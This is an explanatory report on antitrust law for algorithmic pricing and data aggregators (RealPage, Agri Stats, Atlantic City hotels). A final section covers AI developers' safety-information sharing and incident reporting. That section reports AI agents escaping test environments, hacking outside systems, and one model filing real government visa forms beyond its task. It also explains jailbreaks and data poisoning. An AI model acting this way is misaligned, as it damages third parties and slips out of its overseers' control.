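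Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls this the first decision by a federal appeals court to let such a claim past a motion to dismiss. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict with the Ninth Circuit that could interest the Supreme Court. The conflict is smaller than the results suggest. The Ninth Circuit said that its analysis might have changed if the guests had claimed that Cendyn shared confidential data, and that an agreement to follow Cendyn's advice would "undoubtedly" be illegal. The cases differ mainly in how the guests described the software, and neither court has established which description is correct. McKee said that he was drawing no conclusions about how it works. If Cendyn's code resembles Yardi's, the Atlantic City hotels may still win in the same way.

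### Does everything depend on pooling?

*Antitrust At Scale* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reduces the two appeals decisions to whether the algorithm pools competitors' non-public information. If it does, the claim survives, and if each client's data stays separate, "no antitrust theory holds". This test matches the results of all five rulings in the table and gives a company buying software a good first question to ask, but it overstates the law in both directions.

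Keeping rivals' data separate does not protect them if they have agreed to follow the program. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of competing hotels that promise one another to adopt Cendyn's recommendations. That would be price fixing even if every recommendation rested on public data. Judge Bea also discussed a 1960 case in which the court upheld a California car dealers' association's conviction over a printed price list. The list was not binding, and dealers used it only as a starting point for haggling, but they had agreed on that starting point. The five jar makers could commit the same offence by agreeing to follow a free program that used only published prices.

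A claim can also fail even when firms have pooled their data. The students who sued over RealPage lost because they lacked evidence that their landlords had enough market power. The Third Circuit considered the 90 percent acceptance rate and the restrictions on overrides as well as the data, and McKee wrote that a claim might fail if the firms routinely charged something other than the recommended price. Surviving the pleading stage also proves little, because the judge is still assuming that the complaint's allegations are true.

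Court decisions do not clearly cover several kinds of pricing software. One is a model that was trained on pooled data but no longer uses any. Suppose a company trains a program on every landlord's leases for 2024, and in 2026 the program prices each building using only that landlord's records and public listings. The program doesn't use rivals' current lease records, but it may have learned from their old leases how far it can raise a rent before tenants leave. RealPage's settlement covers training as well as daily use, but it does not establish what the law requires of other companies.

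LRO raises a different problem because the landlords entered the information about competitors themselves. The FTC tells businesses they may copy such information from public advertisements. But if the landlords got it by telephoning a competitor's leasing office, the rivals exchanged private data directly and the software only stored it. PYMNTS reports a similar allegation in the complaint against Yardi, that landlords could communicate with competitors through market surveys.

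The Ninth Circuit expressly left open the case of a firm that gives an outside company binding authority to set its prices. A single jar maker that does this has in effect hired a pricing manager. But if all five independently give that authority to the same company, one company sets the prices that five used to set, even if it keeps their data separate. A plaintiff would still have to show either that the five had an agreement or that each contract affected competition, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

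Fast pricing programs that use only public prices may harm customers the most while carrying the least legal risk for sellers. When C cut its price from $210 to $200, it gained $50,000 a month until its rivals noticed. If each rival has a program that finds the cut on C's website and matches it within the hour, C gains almost nothing, so it will not cut its price. The sellers have not shared secrets or promised anything, so Section 1 probably does not apply, but food producers still pay the higher price.

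### What happened to prices

None of the five rulings decided how much the software had raised prices. The most complete figures in the rulings come from Atlantic City, where the guests who sued used the state's gaming statistics. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them, which implies about 19 percent more room revenue.

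For an ordinary hotel this could simply be good business, as it was for the landlord who rented out 93 apartments instead of 97. A casino hotel loses more from an empty room because it also loses the guest's gambling, and these hotels had traditionally kept rooms cheap to fill the casino floor. McKee reasoned that at least one of them should have cut its rates as occupancy fell, unless it knew that the others would not, and wrote that he could "think of no other explanation."

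Other explanations are possible. Hard Rock opened a hotel in Atlantic City in 2018, which would have drawn some guests away from the older hotels whatever they charged. Figures for 2022 also reflect the pandemic and high inflation. The rate increases by 2019 ranged from about $15 a night at Bally's to about $60 at the Tropicana, whereas a cartel's increases might have been more uniform. The state reports that McKee cites show casino winnings falling from about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55 percent in 2019, while rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. If gambling had become less important to these businesses, cheap rooms were a less attractive way to promote it. But the higher room rates could also have caused this change in shares.

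A better test would compare the hotels with similar ones that did not use the software, or compare each hotel's prices before and after it adopted the software. Because the hotels adopted it at different times, a fact the defendants cited in their favour, an economist could see whether a hotel's rates rose when it joined or only once most of its competitors had joined. A rise on joining would suggest that the program was good at pricing, and a later rise would suggest that it worked by reducing competition.

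The Seattle complaint relied on analyses by the renters and by Yardi which found that apartments using the program earned more than the market rent. Yardi used its analysis to sell the program, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Buildings that use such software may also earn more for other reasons, such as being newer than their neighbours. But landlords without the software can raise their rents when the building next door becomes more expensive, in which case comparing users with non-users understates the software's effect.

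Economic theory does not settle whether pricing software raises or lowers prices either. Better data makes it easier to watch competitors, but the Third Circuit also cited work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts increase a firm's temptation to undercut. A hotel that knows a busy weekend is coming knows when undercutting its rivals would be most profitable. This is a reason to expect some pricing software to lower prices, particularly if each firm's program works for that firm alone.

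### Hotels in Britain, state laws and the threat of prosecution

In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into suspected information sharing among major hotel chains through a shared data provider, according to Mayer Brown. The case is closer to Agri Stats than to RealPage in that it concerns information sharing, so the authority may not need to show that anyone followed a recommended price. The European Commission is preparing at least one case involving pricing algorithms, and an official said in March that a "large-scale exercise" was under way. In the European Union, a hotel that knows its software pools rivals' data could face an argument like the one against the Lithuanian travel agencies that kept using their booking system after learning of its discount cap.

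Mayer Brown counts at least twelve American states that have sued or passed laws over pricing algorithms. It advises companies to check disclosure rules in New York, Connecticut and California, some of which are still pending. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2026, requires disclosure of "surveillance pricing", which means using customers' personal data to set what they pay. The rent cases involve a different problem, because a landlord could charge every renter the same advertised price and still have set it with software that its competitors share. A disclosure rule helps customers see how a seller treats them, but it does not restore competition if all the sellers follow the same recommendation.

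Federal officials have also raised the possibility of criminal charges. On May 14, 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, said that "software cannot launder collusion". Mayer Brown took the speech as a signal that prosecutions would follow, although the firm did not name a criminal case over shared pricing software. Such a case would be hard to bring on the facts of the suits so far. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear violations of the per se rule, and Crenshaw and Lasnik disagreed on whether that rule applied to nearly identical complaints. It would be much easier to prosecute rivals who had agreed on a price in person and then used the software to carry it out.

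## What the Agri Stats and RealPage settlements let an aggregator do

The government's cases against Agri Stats and RealPage ended without a trial, so the most detailed official account of what an aggregator may do is in their consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge enters as binding judgments. A North Carolina judge approved RealPage's in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and the Minnesota court approved Agri Stats's that September. Agri Stats may keep publishing averages of its clients' costs and output if the figures are old enough and customers can buy them too. RealPage may not show a landlord rival landlords' private data of any age in its pricing software, but it may train the software on some of that data.

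### The terms side by side

The table sets the decrees beside the safety zone in Statement 6, the health-care policy that the federal agencies withdrew in 2023.

| | Statement 6 safety zone | Agri Stats decree | RealPage decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions | For training, at least 12 months and not from current leases; almost no rivals' private data when the software runs |
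| Minimum contributors | Five, none above 25 percent of a statistic | Three processors, none above 70 percent, in reports covering at least half of US sales | No rule |
| Level of detail | Nothing that identifies a contributor's prices or pay | Totals and averages; no single company's or plant's figures, except on feed | Nothing private from a rival, even averaged, on a landlord's screen |
| Prices | Allowed | None, except in a subsidiary's public reports | Rivals' private rents only for training one model |
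| Geography | No rule | No rule | Training may not pick out areas smaller than the nation, or than a state for three existing models |
| Rankings and flags | No rule | No rankings, contributor lists or counts of contributors | No market rank based on rivals' private rents |
| Who may buy the output | No rule | Anyone in the United States, with exceptions for some production measures | No rule |
| Advice and meetings | No rule | No advice based on rivals' prices | Advisers may use only public data and the client's own; no talk of pricing strategy at user meetings |
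| Monitor | None | Seven years, but the Justice Department may stop after three | Three years, plus up to 18 months |
| Duration | Until the agencies withdrew it | Ten years, or seven if all the plaintiffs agree | Seven years, or four if the Justice Department chooses |

### What Agri Stats may still sell

Under the full judgment, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), Agri Stats has to stop selling its sales reports and may not tell processors what anyone charged for chicken, pork or turkey, even as a national average. Its auditors may still use prices to calculate profits, but the account managers who visit clients may not see them. The ban covers averages because the judgment includes them in its definition of sales data and permits publishing averages only for other kinds of data. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*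 (2026), a lawyers' summary, gives the mistaken impression that Agri Stats may report sales data if it combines the figures.

Prices still affect one report that Agri Stats may publish, on average profits. The report includes a measure called "Sales Impact On Operations Profits". A processor that does poorly on this measure might guess that it charges less than its rivals, but it would no longer know for which products.

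For everything except sales, Agri Stats may publish industry totals, averages, and an average for each quartile of contributors. A processor may see its own figures and its quartile, but not its exact rank or any single rival's figures, even anonymized. These limits matter in the jar makers example, where C's price cut raised its sales from ten million jars to fifteen million. A report listing each firm's output would have exposed the cut, but the industry total would have stayed at fifty million because C took the customers from its rivals.

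Agri Stats' settlement also bars it from naming its contributors or printing the "flag", its term for the number of companies or plants behind a figure. Without that number, a processor that subtracts its own sales from a total cannot tell whether the remainder belongs to one rival or ten.

The rule on contributors is looser than short descriptions usually suggest. In reports that cover at least half of US sales in their part of the market, each figure must use data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70 percent of the data. Reports that cover less apparently need only two processors per figure. An average for a quarter of the industry must include at least three plants, but one company could own all of them.

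The 45-day rule also changes less than it seems to. Agri Stats may publish February's data on April 1, when the figures are 32 to 59 days old and average 45.5 days. Its monthly reports already used data 30 to 60 days old, so the rule mainly stops it from circulating the previous week's figures. January is the only month that doesn't fit this schedule. In a non-leap year its data averages 44 days old on March 1, so Agri Stats would have to wait another day.

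The 90-day rule for production decisions is aimed at figures such as the count of breeding chicks. Those chicks take about six months to start laying, so a processor that reads a report 90 days later still has around three months' notice. However, the processor and its customers will see only the industry-wide figure.

Anyone in the United States may buy the remaining reports, so processors' customers can see the figures too. The price can be no higher than the average that single-plant processors pay. If that average is $1,500 a month, a restaurant chain pays at most $18,000 a year. The chain can try the reports for one month first and does not have to supply any data, though Agri Stats may still require data from processors. The Department of Justice argued that a buyer who knows a seller's costs can better predict the lowest price the seller will accept.

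Agri Stats may share some production measures only with its contributors, including electricity and water use and the death rates of finished flocks. The Department had found no evidence that these could harm competition. Agri Stats may also report the feed that individual, anonymous plants use, if each contributor decides for itself whether to take part. The judgment excludes birds' weights and ages from some of these reports, presumably because a rival could use them to estimate output. A competitor could use a feed recipe to raise chickens more cheaply, but would learn little from it about how many chickens the recipe's owner will sell.

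Agri Stats can still report prices through a subsidiary, Express Markets (EMI), which sells national chicken prices to anyone. The Justice Department said these reports were less detailed and had not been the focus of the case. EMI may normally add a product only if at least five processors make it, none has more than half the sales and three buyers have asked for it. EMI may not show a processor how its own prices compare with the average. It is unclear from the judgment whether the 45-day rule applies to EMI's prices.

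### What RealPage's software may still use

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for training RealPage's models and for "runtime", when the software recommends a rent. At runtime the software may use the landlord's own records and public information, but not other owners' private data, which would let competing landlords set rents based on one another's records.

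There are two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from another owner's building. That building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for two competing owners in one area. The Department of Justice wanted small or new landlords to be able to use the software without giving neighbouring landlords a common source of data. The second exception lets RealPage keep using surveys of competitors that it gathered before September 30, 2024.

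A larger gap concerns data that landlords enter themselves. The runtime ban depends on the judgment's definition of other owners' private data, which excludes anything a landlord types in. A landlord that learns a competitor's occupancy by telephone could apparently enter it and receive a recommendation that reflects it, although RealPage may not pass the figure to anyone else. In explaining the clause, the Department claimed that recommendations would rest only on public data and the owner's own private data, but the judgment's text is not that strict. The American Antitrust Institute asked how much landlord-entered data RealPage could use and how that fitted the settlement's aims.

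RealPage may train its models on other owners' data once the data is at least 12 months old and the lease it comes from has ended. Instead of checking every lease, it may use a copy of its database that is at least 16 months old and treat all the leases in it as ended. The Department reasoned that this would exclude nearly all current leases, since only about 7 percent run for more than a year. RealPage may use other owners' private rents in only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

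RealPage may not train models on private data in a way that shows effects in any area smaller than the whole country, except that its three existing models may go down to state level. News reports often describe the limit as a ban on anything narrower than a state, but that is true only of the existing models. The Department thought the state-level exception safe because states tend to be larger than the metropolitan areas in which landlords compete. Most are, but all of Rhode Island lies within one metropolitan area, so a statewide model there would show effects at a local level.

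Other clauses deal with features that pushed landlords towards higher rents. According to the complaint, RealPage's software would not recommend a rent below a floor but could go above the matching ceiling. It must now be able to go below the floor by the same percentage as it goes above the ceiling, and the landlord chooses that percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make them hard to refuse, and landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance. These terms concern users' freedom to make their own pricing decisions, which also mattered to the Third Circuit in the Atlantic City case.

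The decree requires RealPage's compliance officer, or someone else trained in antitrust law, to attend the meetings it holds for competing landlords. The monitor may inspect source code and documents and interview staff. Yardi won its California case by showing a judge its code, and RealPage has to give similar evidence regularly, even if no one sues.

### What a landlord has to do

LivCor, one of the landlords the Justice Department accused, uses its own pricing program. It settled with the Department and, separately, with nine states. The Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) sets out the states' terms, which apply only to LivCor's properties in those states. LivCor's program may not use outsiders' private data to set rents or train its models. It also may not combine rents, discounts or occupancy from buildings that LivCor manages for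 different owners, though it may pool other data, such as the number of tenant applications.

LivCor may buy someone else's software if the seller certifies that the program keeps competitors' data apart. It must give the states 30 days' notice, and it may not agree with other landlords on which program to use. That last term targets the agreement among competitors that forms the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The states also barred LivCor from exchanging private data by telephone, text message, survey or shared spreadsheet when it sets rents, so that it cannot replace the software with direct exchanges.

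The terms are looser if LivCor buys from RealPage. Other software must not have been trained on any competitor's private data, but RealPage's may be trained on such data once it is a year old, and LivCor may use it without a certificate because a court has approved RealPage's decree. LivCor paid the states $7 million, as Greystar had, and did not admit wrongdoing. In July 2026 Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, became the fifth defendant to settle with the Department. Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination* (2026) describes similar limits on Willow Bridge's software and a ban on attending RealPage's meetings of competing landlords.

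### One report under both decrees

Suppose that courts had imposed the same terms on the jar makers' aggregator. On March 5 it planned to send the five firms a report on February with these lines:

- each firm's price and output, beside its name
- the average cost of fuel, $50 per thousand jars
- the furnaces that each firm has decided to shut down this summer

Under the Agri Stats terms, the aggregator would have to wait until April 1 to issue the report, delete the prices, including the average of $210, and replace the five output figures with the total of fifty million jars. The fuel average could stay. A could also learn that its own cost of $62 put it among the most expensive quarter, which is enough to prompt its managers to check the furnace. Averages for each quarter of the industry would need at least twelve factories, so the aggregator would have to remove them if each firm has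 only one factory. The furnace line could give only the industry total for shutdowns that firms had decided on by January 1. The aggregator would then have to offer the report to the food producers.

The $210 average might return in a separate price report like EMI's. Five firms make the jars, none has more than half the sales, and only three food producers would need to request the report. The aggregator could not tell A that it charges $10 less than average, but A could easily calculate that itself. The ban on such comparisons does more good in the meat industry, where matching hundreds of cuts and package sizes was much of what processors paid Agri Stats for.

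Under the RealPage terms, the program at C's order desk may not show C the average price or its rivals' output in April, or in any later year. It may suggest a price based on C's own invoices and any prices that C's rivals publish. The program could train on the other firms' February invoices from the following February if the contracts behind them had ended, but it could use the invoice prices only to predict whether a customer would renew. RealPage's decree does not mention costs such as fuel, so the aggregator could probably still sell average fuel costs separately, provided nobody used them to recommend prices.

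The same February figures could therefore be published after a month under the Agri Stats decree but never under the RealPage decree. The Justice Department treated Agri Stats as a seller of reports with some legitimate uses, but it treated RealPage's product as a tool for setting prices and saw no reason for a landlord to need a rival's private figures.

### Do the terms go far enough?

The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), an advocacy group, condemned the Department for "dropping" the Agri Stats case. Its statement drew attention to the company's consulting service. The judgment stops Agri Stats's staff from discussing rivals' prices with clients, but the same employee may still advise several competitors about everything else.

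The main objection to the deal is that the exchange continues, now open to buyers too. Processors will still send Agri Stats their costs and output and get averages back, although the Department's complaint had asked the court to ban Agri Stats and EMI permanently from helping competitors exchange sensitive information. The Department replies that the decree achieves "all or substantially all" of what it could have won at trial, without the time, expense and uncertainty. That is fair for the sales reports, which Agri Stats has to abandon entirely. For costs and output, the Department got less than it asked for, though a judge might also have refused to ban harmless averages.

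Giving buyers access to the reports helps a grocery chain bargain over the price of chicken, but it cannot make processors raise more chickens. A processor that learns from a report that industry output is falling can hold back its own output just as easily when its customers know it too. To limit this harm, the Department relies on the age of the data and the ban on individual figures, though it accepts that averages can also do harm.

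The Department's statistical evidence cannot show whether most of the harm came from Agri Stats's sales reports, as the Department believes, or whether cost and output reports did some of it. With the settlement, the Department published the size of the price changes that the economist Marc Rysman found, which the 2025 court papers had redacted. After processors stopped taking part in Agri Stats, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent, allowing for other influences on price. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent when the bacon reports began and fell by about 8.6 percent when they ended. These estimates seem to measure the effect of having the reports at all, rather than the effect of each kind of report.

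The decree may provide a better test, because chicken processors are losing the sales reports but keeping the others. If chicken prices fell by a similar amount, after allowing for feed costs and demand, that would support the Department's choice of which reports to end.

EMI is another weak point. The complaint said EMI and Agri Stats shared a building and staff, and quoted processors who called them "one and the same". The judgment forbids EMI from bringing back the sales reports under its own name, but the monitor will have to check that it complies.

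Critics of the RealPage deal worry that many landlords in a city will still set rents with the same program. The American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem. The limits on data and the freedom to refuse a recommendation address the conduct in the complaint, but they would do less if landlords voluntarily accepted nearly every recommendation from one program. The monitor's reports may be the only way to find out whether that happens, and the Department will generally keep them confidential.

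Both decrees also rely on monitors whose terms are likely to end before the decrees do. RealPage's monitor will serve for three years, or at most four and a half, while the decree can last seven. The Department may dismiss Agri Stats's monitor after three years of a ten-year decree if the company has complied, cooperated and appointed a compliance officer. The Department can still demand documents and interviews after that, but it would have to know when to do so without a monitor's help.

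### Whom the decrees bind

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge reviewing a government antitrust settlement decides only whether it is in the public interest, and courts generally defer to the Department's view of its own case. Neither decree is binding precedent.

The decrees bind the two companies and anyone who knowingly helps them break the terms. If Agri Stats sent Tyson a list of rival processors' prices next year, the court could hold Agri Stats in contempt, and Tyson too if it knew of the judgment and took part. A new benchmarking firm that sent Tyson the same list would not be in contempt. The government could sue that firm under Section 1, but would have to prove its case from the start.

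Lawyers will still read the settlement terms as advice. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls the deal "critical guidance" on how officials judge information exchanges. Omeed Assefi of the Antitrust Division encouraged this reading when he called it a "significant red flag" if companies share data with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. The settlements' numerical limits are a poorer guide than his remark. In the RealPage case, the Department wrote that the right limits on private data require an "industry- and fact-specific analysis", and it explained the 12-month rule by the usual length of a lease. The 45-day rule was fitted to Agri Stats's publishing schedule, so it may not suit an aggregator in another industry.

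The settlements would also not protect an aggregator from other plaintiffs. In a suit against Agri Stats or RealPage, neither the plaintiff nor the company can use the federal decree as proof of whether the company broke the law. North Carolina's case against RealPage was still active after the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. RealPage argued that the federal deal had made the states' claims moot, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject that argument.

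Private claims have cost the companies' clients much more than the government's did. In October 2026 a Tennessee judge approved about $360 million in settlements for renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said this was "not the final word necessarily" on pricing by algorithm. In November, about two months after the Agri Stats decree took effect, an Illinois judge approved about $90 million in settlements that direct buyers of turkey had reached with six producers and Agri Stats (Wood, 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

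## How AI developers began pooling safety data, 2023 to 2026

While the Justice Department was suing Agri Stats and RealPage, the leading AI developers were starting to pool safety information. They compete for the same customers and guard their plans closely, but each can learn from the others' accidents and from attacks on the others' models. They first pooled information through a private association. By late 2026 the US government was also running a clearinghouse for software flaws, California and the European Union required developers to report some incidents, and three developers were planning a standards body.

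### An association of six developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations, and it does not lobby. Members pay for it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

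In this respect the Frontier Model Forum resembles the flooring makers' association of the 1920s more than Agri Stats. The Forum would have counted as a third party under Statement 6, but its board has no seats for customers or the public. In 2023 the founders planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. *Our mission* mentions only the operating board.

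Membership depends partly on how the Forum defines a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still meet this definition, but a company that is two years behind probably cannot, even though people attack its models too.

### What the members share

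In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, and data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the data that a model learns from.
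- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who the attackers might be, how they work and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting without human direction.

Suppose a tester at one company finds that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if she asks for the explanation as dialogue in a play. The company shares the prompt with the other five, which try it on their own models and block it if it works. They learn nothing about the first company's prices or customers. But the pool has to circulate the prompt itself, because knowing that companies found an average of forty jailbreaks last month would not help anyone stop one. A three-month delay, like the one in Statement 6,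 would give attackers three months to use the prompt.

Information about capabilities of concern comes closer to being competitively sensitive. If a developer reports that a model still in training can break into networks that earlier models could not, its rivals learn how strong its next product is likely to be, much as a count of breeding chicks indicates future chicken supply. The Forum's published categories do not distinguish between released and unreleased models.

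The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, gives the fullest public account of the agreement. So far only the six members have taken part. They may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The list does not include setting prices or planning a product launch.

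Policing how a company uses information is harder than limiting what it sees, because a researcher who has read about a rival's model cannot forget it when she returns to work on her own company's model. In its brief and on its web page, the Forum summarises the agreement without reproducing it. It does not explain there whether a report carries the contributor's name, who checks how recipients use it, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance but does not describe them.

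According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many reports members had shared or give an example of a flaw that a member had fixed, so outsiders cannot judge how much the pool has achieved. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and was also exploring how to share information with governments.

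The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which a legitimate researcher and an attacker might both send. Sharing a test probably carries less antitrust risk than sharing results. A developer can use a common test to check its own model for dangerous answers without knowing anyone else's score, whereas jar maker A needed its rivals' fuel costs to judge its furnace. The Forum's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* reports more than $10 million for safety research through a partner fund, some of it for a test of what models can do in virology.

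### Copied models

By April 2026, members were reportedly also using the Forum to protect their commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company that wants a cheap imitation of a strong model can ask it a very large number of questions and use the replies as training examples. The three developers regard this as a violation of their terms of service, and were most worried about Chinese competitors.

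Suppose one developer notices several hundred accounts that share a payment method and ask similar questions round the clock. It closes them, and whoever runs them opens new accounts with a rival. If the first developer has told the rival about the pattern, the rival can recognise it and close the new accounts too.

The developers can argue that pooling information about copying is a safety matter, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But a copier also sells a competing model, often at a lower price, and the pool helps its members hold that competitor back, which sharing a jailbreak does not do. The legal risk depends on what the members do with the information. If each decides for itself whether to close a suspicious account, the arrangement looks like the money transmitters' database of dropped agents, which FTC staff did not intend to challenge. An agreement to turn a customer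 away would look more like the toy makers' boycott of the warehouse clubs. It is also unclear which of the three categories copying belongs to. It might count as a threat, but a paying customer who breaks the terms of service is an odd case of unauthorised access.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May brief, the Forum argued that people often confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps developers, researchers and governments prepare for trouble. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, normally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the affected developer's staff.

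Two months later, an accident called for all three. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. Shutting out the agent and repairing the damage were incident response, and OpenAI's notice to EU authorities was incident reporting. Information sharing would have meant telling other developers how the agent got out, so that they could check their own test environments.

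On July 30 Anthropic gave them reason to check when it disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. This happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The Forum wants governments to keep the duty to report narrow. It argues that companies would share less about near misses with other developers if doing so also obliged them to report to a regulator. It also argues that very broad definitions would make serious incidents harder to spot among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports. These concerns are sensible, but the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a high threshold.

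### Reports that the law requires

California and the European Union already require some reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that neither set of rules worked as one might expect in the Hugging Face case. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned about this and other recent incidents from the companies involved, outside researchers and government testers. One of the year's best-known AI accidents fell below California's threshold, which is evidence, at least so far, against the Forum's worry about too many reports.

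Rival developers do not receive these reports, so the same danger of coordination does not arise, though they may later receive combined information. Under California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must combine and anonymise them in a yearly report from 2027. The state will then be an aggregator, but contributing will be compulsory.

The federal government is also moving toward incident reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode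 itself. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

A rival that read the visa report would learn that a model may look for a live website when a practice one fails, and could test its own models for the same behavior. It would learn very little about what Anthropic planned to charge or sell.

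Australia announced plans for mandatory incident notices on November 10, 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet addressed whether it would limit how the information in companies' reports can be used, which could affect how frankly developers write them.

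### The government as tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, deals with evaluation data rather than accidents. It partners with leading developers to test their models for safety. The developers provide access to the models, and the government produces the data.

A tester that examines several developers' models can compare them, sometimes before release. In that sense CAISI is like the Agri Stats analyst who had seen every client's books. Rivals learn nothing from one another if CAISI gives each developer only its own results, but staff who tell one developer how another's model performed, even in passing, are carrying information between competitors. Lau and colleagues do not give the terms of the partnerships, so their account leaves unclear what CAISI may pass on and to whom.

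Unlike chicken processors, AI developers may hesitate to share an alarming result because the Commerce Department, which tests their models through CAISI, can also restrict the models' sale. In June 2026, after the department had placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took part in talks with the company about restoring access to them. The controls ended around the start of July, and Fall left that month after three months in the job.

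Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, added a second track. According to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the order directs agencies to identify the most capable models through a classified process and to negotiate voluntary access to them before release. Competitors would find it hard to misuse classified results or to learn from them.

### Gold Eagle

The same order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War, and companies take part voluntarily.

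Coordination is needed because AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them. If three banks use different models to scan the same web server software and all find the same hole, the software's maker could get three reports in three formats and have to work out that they describe one problem. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets CISA's standards then opens a case in VINCE, the agency's existing system for telling software makers about flaws. The maker can then prepare a patch. Gold Eagle is also meant to get the checked information to system operators and federal agencies faster.

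Gold Eagle does the same preparatory work as Agri Stats, but the data describes a product that the contributors use, not their own business. A bank cannot predict another bank's interest rates from a security flaw in a web server. Contributors worry instead about reporting flaws, which a lawyer cited in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, warns could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

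It was also unclear at first who would be able to use the system, which was not open to the public, according to *Gold Eagle Initiative* by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

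### A standards body of the developers' own

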